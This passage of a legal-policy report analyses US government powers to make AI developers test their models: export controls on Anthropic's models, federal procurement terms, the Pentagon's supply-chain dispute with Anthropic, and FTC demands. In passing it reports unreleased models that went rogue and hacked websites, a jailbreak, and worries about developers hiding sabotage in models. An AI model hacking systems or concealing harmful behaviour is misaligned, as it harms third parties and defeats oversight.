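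At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before the first letter. He replied that this kind of assessment was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI's work therefore probably influenced the decision to lift the controls as well. But that doesn't amount to a rule that Anthropic had to pass a CAISI test. Nobody published a pass mark, and the three commitments in the last letter were about the company's future conduct.

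Officials also skipped licensing, the step at which they would normally set such a condition. The 12 June letter to Anthropic included instructions for applying for a licence through BIS's usual online portal (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and BIS could have granted one on condition that CAISI tested each new version. Instead, Lutnick removed the licence requirement by letter after private talks.

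Testing may still have become part of the deal to end the controls. On the day they ended, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to help with the tests. If this promise is one of the "commitments" in Lutnick's letter, refusing a future test could bring back the licence requirement. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms are undisclosed, so only the two parties know whether the promise is among them.

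### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is the part of ECRA that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

The text supports the government in one respect, because its examples of interim controls include telling a person that a licence is needed. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Six days after the order, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether the government had followed this process. They also asked for the technical evaluations and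 red-team reports behind the order, and for the criteria for lifting it.

Kessler told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That is a reasonable answer about is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't address the separate process for identifying an emerging technology. ECRA's general exemption from public comment doesn't clearly settle the matter either, because Congress wrote the comment period for that process into ECRA itself. On the public record, this was the weaker of Lutnick's two grounds.

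### The military-intelligence power

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS doesn't have to put the item on the control list first, and the section has no public-comment step.

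Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities in cyberattacks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible basis, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit section 744.22 far better than the Amazon jailbreak, but the report relied on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

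The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this. The best argument for such breadth is probably that a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up with a Canadian address, so a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. But BIS has the power to require licences for "specific" exports, and a requirement that covers all of them does not seem specific. An order covering customers in the listed countries, plus a duty to check identities elsewhere, would have been much safer in court.

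### Is using a model an export?

A more basic problem with both grounds is that they apply to exports, and Fable's users receive only answers, not the model. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

BIS had taken a consistent position on similar services for years. In 2009 it advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing power over the internet, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology (quoted in comments to the agency by BSA, a software industry group, 2023). In 2011 it concluded that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data (Nixon Peabody, 2011). In 2014 it issued an opinion on software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and industry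 had relied on them heavily.

A judge might give the opinions less weight than the industry does. Nixon Peabody pointed out at the time that the 2009 opinion covered a limited set of facts. Renting out a computer is also different from renting out a system that can itself find the flaws in a foreign ministry's network. But a 2016 rule also supports the industry's position. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, BIS explained in that rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it, so a company has to reveal technology to release it.

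The essay predicts that the government will respond by citing distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. A Chinese company that asks Fable millions of questions could use the answers to copy some of its abilities, and Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Distillation may take much less work than rebuilding a large program by hand, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does suggest that the regulations were not written to cover every way of extracting something valuable.

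Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that an answer from Fable containing working attack code could itself be controlled technology. A foreign user who got that answer would plainly have received the technology. But Lutnick banned all foreign use, including harmless requests such as those for recipes. Rozenshtein argues that the department would have to justify this by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers. The results of a CAISI test would then be central evidence in court, though they might not have helped the department if CAISI really did think the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

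The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA to let BIS control foreigners' remote access to covered items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. A pending bill is only modest evidence of what an older law means, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. But if the government claimed the power under current law, it would have to explain why BIS had read the law the other way since 2009. Judges no longer have to accept BIS's reading, and in the tariff case the Supreme Court was suspicious of a power that no President had previously found in the statute.

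Given these objections together, a court would more likely than not have found the order unlawful as applied to ordinary foreign customers. The order had a much stronger legal basis as applied to employees who handled the weights.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a US company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and the emergency economic powers act, IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also raised IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

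Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on that question or on the government's reading of the law. The department did not reply when Reuters asked about its authority.

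Kessler's testimony suggests that BIS would do the same again. A committee member asked how the government could get the next developer to take part in pre-release testing, which is voluntary under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they didn't take part. A developer with hundreds of millions of users loses a great deal in the weeks it takes to get a hearing, so even a legally doubtful order gives the government strong bargaining power.

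### What a licence requirement would miss

Export controls don't apply to a release limited to US persons. The 12 June letter covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law that phrase refers to transfers within a foreign country. A developer that checked its customers' identity documents could have kept serving American citizens and permanent residents without a licence or a test. Fable became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic had no system ready for checking identities. BIS would still have influence over most developers, because they would not want to lose their foreign customers.

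Published weights are a more serious gap, because the regulations generally no longer apply once a developer lets anyone download a model without restrictions. This is also the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion because Fable was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but could not obtain or share the software. BIS might try to narrow the exclusion for dangerous models, but that would raise questions about whether publishing them is protected speech.

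Export controls also don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, provided that only US persons in the United States have access to its weights and technical details. Few leading developers could meet that condition, because they employ many foreign researchers. Giving one of them controlled weights is probably a deemed export, although a company could argue that weights are closer to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes. Sending the weights to a data centre or office abroad would be an ordinary export.

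This gives BIS a possible way to require tests of an unreleased model. BIS could require a developer to get a licence before foreign staff work with the weights, and make testing by CAISI a condition of the licence. The developer could refuse and take those employees off the project. Rozenshtein warns that this could lock out some of the people who know how to fix the model, and would over time make it harder for US companies to recruit abroad. The department seems to have recognised the problem, because its first concession exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

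IEEPA would fill few of these gaps. It covers some services that export law may not, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order, because it exempts informational materials and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The closest the government has come to using IEEPA for model oversight was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have made US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports. It would have alerted officials to foreign customers' training runs but would not have required anyone to test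 the models.

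## What testing can a government demand as a customer or funder?

A company that offers its model only to Americans can largely avoid export controls, but it may still want the US government as a customer. A customer can ask for any test the seller will agree to, and the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and it usually covers only the product for sale. Several courts have rejected contract terms that apply to the rest of a supplier's business. In 2026, two courts disagreed about how severely the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms.

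### How a testing duty gets into a contract

An agency usually starts a purchase with a solicitation, which sets out what the agency wants and the terms a seller must accept. For an AI model, the agency could ask for existing test reports with each bid, set a minimum score, or reserve the right to run its own tests before paying. Once a company signs, the agency can reject a model that fails, or end the contract if the company withholds results it promised.

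The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, prescribes clauses for whole classes of contract. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners, which must include detailed duties to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. The regulation could prescribe a clause on AI testing in the same way. Its general clause for commercial products already lets the government inspect or test whatever the seller tenders for acceptance. If the seller offers access through an interface, such testing probably means sending prompts to the finished product.

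Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, directs agencies to write AI contracts that let them keep evaluating a system after they buy it and that require the seller to give notice before adding new AI features. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI (roughly, AI that drives decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety) before using it. An agency that can't access the underlying model may test the system by querying it and studying the answers, or by giving the seller test data and collecting the results. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

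A third memorandum, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It directs agencies to collect basic documents about a language model, such as the developer's published summary of how the model works and performs. The order told OMB to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Civilian purchasing policy therefore covers records, testing through an interface and notice of changes, but does not require the weights. The memoranda bind only agencies, so a seller has no obligations under them until an official puts the terms in its contract.

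### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, so one standard GSA clause could affect many AI sales. GSA drafted such a clause in March 2026, and its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told officials to insert it in all GSA solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft included requirements on performance and on how the seller manages changes, and it would have overridden the seller's own terms of service.

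Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* points out that the draft also covered AI that a contractor merely uses to do its work. A consulting firm that used a chatbot to write a report for an agency might have had to make sure the chatbot's developer met GSA's terms. This would have extended the clause to developers that had never signed a federal contract, if they wanted to keep the firm as a customer.

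GSA published a revised draft on 17 June with a narrower title, about safeguarding data within large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties for contractors that process government data with these models, covering data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. GSA now seems more concerned with how the government's data is handled than with what a model can do. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Even if GSA adopts the clause, it would be a poor basis for demanding tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

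### What the Pentagon tests before it uses a model

The best public account of a federal customer testing frontier models is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes how Claude gets onto military systems, using evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They send the model prompts that imitate the intended uses, then compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests, and it can't see the Pentagon's prompts once the model is in use.

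The Pentagon also controls changes to the models it deploys. A deployed model stays as it is until Anthropic trains a replacement, which has to go through testing and approval again. A civilian agency that uses a model on the developer's own servers lacks this control. The developer can change the model or its filters at any time, so a contract term requiring notice of changes matters much more to that agency.

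Buying a model can also give the government access to a version that the public doesn't get. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov may still have been trained to refuse some requests, so it is not the unsafeguarded version that a tester of dangerous capabilities would want, but it is closer to one than the commercial product is. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

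These tests are limited to a customer's concerns, which are whether Claude is secure and does what the military needs. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon also checks whether a member of the public could use the commercial version to make a pathogen.

### Models the contract leaves out

A contract for Claude Gov gives the Pentagon no right to examine models that Anthropic is still training or uses only in-house. The Pentagon can delay its own use of a new model, but not the model's release to everyone else. To get more rights, it would have to add terms to the contract, such as a requirement that the seller submit every model above a certain capability for testing before release.

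The Institute for Law & AI suggested a clause that would bar federal contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced model until outside or government experts had cleared it. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal business, so the institute also proposed requiring contractors to refuse to deal with companies that don't follow the rules. It called this second step novel and aggressive but thought it would probably hold up in court, a prediction that looks doubtful after the events of 2026.

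Grants work similarly, except that the President has less power over them. Congress controls spending, so grant conditions normally need to come from legislation, although agencies often have a lot of discretion in running a grant programme. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used that discretion to produce an April 2024 framework under which recipients of federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. A science agency could similarly require grant recipients to test a large model before publishing its weights, if the agency's statute allowed it.

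An agency that lends out a government supercomputer could put the same duty in the user agreement. Unlike most other testers, it would already have the newly trained weights on its machine, so it could ask for a test before the researchers took them away. Either condition would mostly affect universities and small open-model projects, since the leading developers have private money and train on commercial or company-owned computers.

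### The link to economy and efficiency

The Procurement Act of 1949, which aims at an "economical and efficient" system of buying, gives the President power to add terms to contracts across the government. Courts have generally asked whether an order has a reasonably close link, or nexus, to that aim. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI called this test lenient and expected an order requiring safety terms in AI contracts to survive it. Mehra wanted judges to apply a similar test to the Defense Production Act.

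Court rulings on the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors make this less certain. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause that, in effect, required contractors' employees to be vaccinated. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss less work, so contractors would finish jobs faster and more cheaply. Federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits sided against the mandate in 2022 and early 2023. They accepted that the President can manage government purchasing, but doubted that Congress had let him manage the health of contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate, then withdrew its decision as moot after Biden ended the requirement. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

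A testing clause is easier to defend if it covers the model the agency is buying. Checking that a product works, and that an outsider can't easily manipulate it, is part of buying sensibly. A clause that made the seller test every model it owns would be much harder to connect to the purchase, because the government would be using its contracts to regulate products it isn't buying. Some cases would fall in between. For example, if a developer's in-house model wrote much of the product's code, the agency could plausibly say that it needed to know whether that model had inserted flaws.

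### Conditions on speech

The Constitution also limits what the government can ask in return for money. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would make it harder to work with the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the requirement violated the First Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme.

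This unconstitutional-conditions rule shouldn't stop an agency from asking for test results on a model it buys, because the results describe the product and the seller remains free to express its own views about AI. A contract that made the developer publicly endorse the government's opinion of AI risk, or stop publishing its own safety research, would be very vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A condition on how the developer's public chatbot answers political questions would also be legally risky, because the government isn't buying those answers.

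The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved the same distinction between the purchase and the rest of the company's business. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, cited the HIV case in a brief supporting Anthropic and argued that the Pentagon had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract.

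Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. Hegseth held that the military should decide how to use lawful tools and that no vendor could have a veto. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the military without the restrictions.

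Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Formal designations followed within days under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, passed in 2018, defines the risk similarly but refers to "any person".

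The direct contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure came from the measures aimed at other agencies and at private companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

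### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations had different routes of review. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the presidential ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation were not protected speech, and that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's four-page justification, complained in it that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that two days after writing it, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

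She found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that its conduct didn't fit section 3252. In her reading, Congress was worried about hidden sabotage, which is quite different from openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to Lawfare's notes from the hearing, a government lawyer said that an across-the-board ban would be getting into regulation. That concession is the main reason to doubt the institute's plan for making contractors avoid non-compliant developers. The government might do better with a formal purchasing rule than with a social media post, but it would still need a law that allowed it.

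Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, let the designation under section 4713 stand. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that possible financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority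 also rejected the constitutional claims.

Both rulings can stand because they involve different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's order blocks the broader bans. But the two courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a critical supplier this way.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, makes a related complaint about uncertainty. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.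 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no decision had surfaced by 5 December.

### If a seller refuses to be tested

Neither court had to rule on a testing term, because Anthropic had cooperated with the Pentagon's tests. But testing still affected the outcome in California, where the government's main remaining argument was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and had offered no evidence that those tests would miss such a change.

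The appeals judges seemed less willing to rely on tests. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model would still be unpredictable, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is reasonable, since current tests can't rule out a flaw that a developer has deliberately concealed. But the same is true of every other company's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI supplier it no longer trusted.

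If a developer refused to share its red-team results or let Pentagon staff test a new version, the appeals court's approach would probably give the Pentagon a better reason to exclude it than Anthropic's refusal did, because the Pentagon would have no way to check for the kind of tampering the 2018 law covers. Lin's reasoning would make it harder to call the company a saboteur, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy the model. In either case, the government wouldn't get its test. The threat of lost sales works only on a company that values those sales more than what it is refusing to give up, and Anthropic had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

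Anthropic kept cooperating after it lost the government's business. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, it briefed senior officials on Mythos before making the model available outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. No contract term appears to have required the briefing.

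## What can the Federal Trade Commission demand from an AI developer?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make an AI company hand over its existing test records and explain them under oath, sometimes including records about unreleased products. It probably can't order the company to run new tests. A developer can't opt out of an FTC investigation the way it can give up government contracts. In October 2026, the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents.

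### Civil investigative demands and section 6(b) orders

The FTC can investigate whether someone has broken the law by issuing a civil investigative demand (CID), an order to produce documents, answers or testimony before any lawsuit. It can also send a CID to a company it doesn't suspect, such as an outside testing firm that may hold relevant evidence. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising the investigation, which can cover a whole industry. Any one commissioner can then sign individual demands. Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the law it may violate.

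A section 6(b) order requires a company to file a special report. The FTC uses these orders to study an industry and doesn't need to suspect anyone of a violation. The commissioners approve the orders by vote. The FTC can open an investigation based on what it reads in a report.

A company that objects usually starts by negotiating with FTC staff, who often agree to narrow a request. It can also petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, although that means asking the agency that issued the demand to change its mind. If the petition fails, the company can refuse to comply and wait for the FTC to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. (A company that is late with a special report can run up a daily fine, but one too small to worry a frontier developer.)

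A company normally can't challenge an FTC demand in court before the FTC asks a court to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) traces this rule to a 1927 Supreme Court case, in which the Court reasoned that a demand does no harm until the agency tries to enforce it. That reasoning applies less well to a company that is about to sell shares to the public and has to tell investors about the dispute. Once the FTC goes to court, the lenient *Morton Salt* test favors it.

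### Deceptive and unfair conduct

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A CID about model testing has to be relevant to one or the other. According to the Institute for Law & AI, conduct is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that is material, meaning that it could affect their choices. Conduct is unfair if it meets all three parts of a different test:

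- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested its new model and found that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon. The experts actually had two days with an early version and reported that they couldn't rule the danger out. The FTC could prove the statement false by comparing the announcement with the experts' report. It would not have to show that the developer meant to mislead or that anyone was hurt. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material. The developer could try to rebut this by arguing that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its results on biological weapons, but a company that puts a safety result in its launch announcement presumably thinks customers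 care about it.

The FTC has already brought similar cases about simpler products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. A developer that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers without checking could therefore face FTC action even if the chatbot turns out to be safe. This requirement is the closest the law on deception comes to a duty to test, though a developer can largely avoid it by making fewer claims.

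Suppose a developer releases a companion chatbot without checking how it responds to users who talk about suicide, though such conversations are easy to foresee, and says nothing about its testing. Without a false statement to cite, the FTC would probably have to argue that the release was unfair. It can act on likely harm, but it would have to show that a test would probably have revealed dangerous responses and that the developer could have fixed them. The developer would answer that parents could have used the controls it provided, or that the chatbot helps far more people than it hurts.

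The FTC could easily lose if the judge weighs the injury against the chatbot's whole benefit to millions of users, but it has a good case if the judge counts only the money and time the developer saved by skipping the test. Data-security law gives some support to the narrower comparison. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham for unfairly weak security after hackers stole guests' payment details. The judges described the comparison as between the expected harm and the cost of better security.

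The FTC has also treated a failure to test as part of an unfair practice. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and that staff had confronted innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid settled, so no judge ruled on the theory. The case also involved people already harmed by the company's own use of the technology. If a stranger used a model to attack a water system, by contrast, the FTC would have to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime, and most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers.

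The Institute for Law & AI points to a doctrine covering companies that give others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. The FTC used it in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. The doctrine looks less promising now, because Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in that case as a commissioner, has become the FTC's chairman, and the agency cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. The institute also cites commentators who call the FTC's unfairness authority an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

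The FTC can therefore prosecute a misstatement much more easily than a failure to test. It can prove the misstatement largely from the developer's own words and files, without persuading a judge how much testing is enough when there is no agreed standard.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand (CID) that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC was investigating OpenAI's data security and whether its products had harmed consumers, including by making false statements about real people that caused "reputational harm". The FTC asked what procedures OpenAI followed before it released a product. It also asked for a list of the times OpenAI had held back a language model because of safety risks, so its questions already covered unreleased models.

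No complaint or settlement from this investigation had surfaced by 5 December 2026, and it is unclear whether the FTC ever closed it.

### The 2025 orders on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send section 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to seven companies. *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* (Truță, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

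The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion product so broadly that it covers most general chatbots. A program qualifies if it uses generative AI and can imitate human conversation, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. The order also covers products that a company "is developing or plans to deploy".

Companies that had built their own models had to describe how they had "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed the model". They also had to describe, with supporting documents:

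- their assessments of possible harm before the first release and before each major update
- the measurements and pass marks they used to decide whether a version was ready
- every safeguard they considered or tested before release, and why they rejected any they didn't use
- the job title of whoever approved each release.

The FTC also wanted documents about concerns employees had raised. These would be particularly useful because a polished test report may leave out staff disagreements about the test's quality.

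The companies had 45 days to reply, and an official from each had to swear to its report. The FTC promised to publish confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form. Parents may therefore never learn from this study how a particular chatbot did in its tests.

No report or case based on the answers had become public by 5 December 2026. FTC studies can take years. The agency began one on social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

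### The 2026 investigation of frontier developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) says it began that summer.

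The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, two and a half times the length of the 2023 demand. According to a person familiar with the demands, the FTC sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators could use the marketing and safeguard records to build a deception case by comparing what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

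On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. No complaint or settlement had become public by 5 December.

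Some of the incidents behind the investigation involved unreleased models that hacked websites. Such models pose a legal problem for the FTC, because a model that a company uses only in-house has no customers to deceive or injure. But people who use a hacked website are consumers too, and they can lose money or private data. A company may also have made public promises about how securely it tests new models. Either the harm to those people or the promises would give the FTC a plausible reason to demand records about an unreleased model.

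### New tests and access to the model

The law on CIDs covers documents, "tangible things", written reports, testimony and answers to questions, while section 6(b) covers reports and answers. Neither mentions running a test. In the chatbot orders, the FTC told companies to respond "using information in Your possession, custody, or control". If a company couldn't answer a question fully, it had to supply what it had and explain the gap. A company that had never tested its chatbot on conversations about self-harm could therefore say so without having to run the test.

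Some of the questions still required new work. The FTC asked how many minutes users at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles spent with a chatbot each month. It also asked how often the chatbot produced sexual content, by user age group. A company that had never counted this might have to run a classifier over millions of old conversations to answer fully. That is fairly close to an evaluation, since it measures how the model behaves. But it uses conversations that had already happened, whereas asking the model a new set of biological-weapons questions would create new evidence.

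The FTC may not need such an order for a model that is already on sale. In a 2025 CID to Media Matters, a media watchdog, the agency asked for the data sets and code needed to replicate the group's studies. It could likewise ask a developer for its test questions and scoring software, then buy an ordinary subscription and repeat the tests itself. This would show whether the public version matches the developer's claims, but not what the model could do with its safeguards off.

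The FTC could argue that it can demand a model's weights, or a version without safeguards, because both are electronic data and therefore a kind of document. The argument has some force, because the FTC's definition of a document incorporates the federal court rule on evidence, which includes "data compilations" in any medium. But the agency would have to explain why a consumer-protection inquiry needed the whole model when records and testimony might be enough. No FTC demand for a frontier model's weights is publicly known.

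The FTC can seek more access if it sues, because each side in a federal lawsuit can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information. A judge can set conditions to protect trade secrets. But the FTC would first need enough evidence to file a complaint, so a lawsuit wouldn't help in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Nonprofits

The FTC Act mostly covers businesses run for profit. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, notes that the agency has no authority to regulate nonprofit organisations. This exemption doesn't help OpenAI much, because the company that sells ChatGPT is a for-profit business, even though a nonprofit foundation controls it.

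METR has a better claim to the exemption, and the FTC would have trouble suing it for an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC could still seek METR's records as evidence about someone else, because it can send a CID to any person who may have relevant information. Those records might include test results or correspondence that a developer would rather not volunteer. Curi reported in October that the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

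### Claims of retaliation

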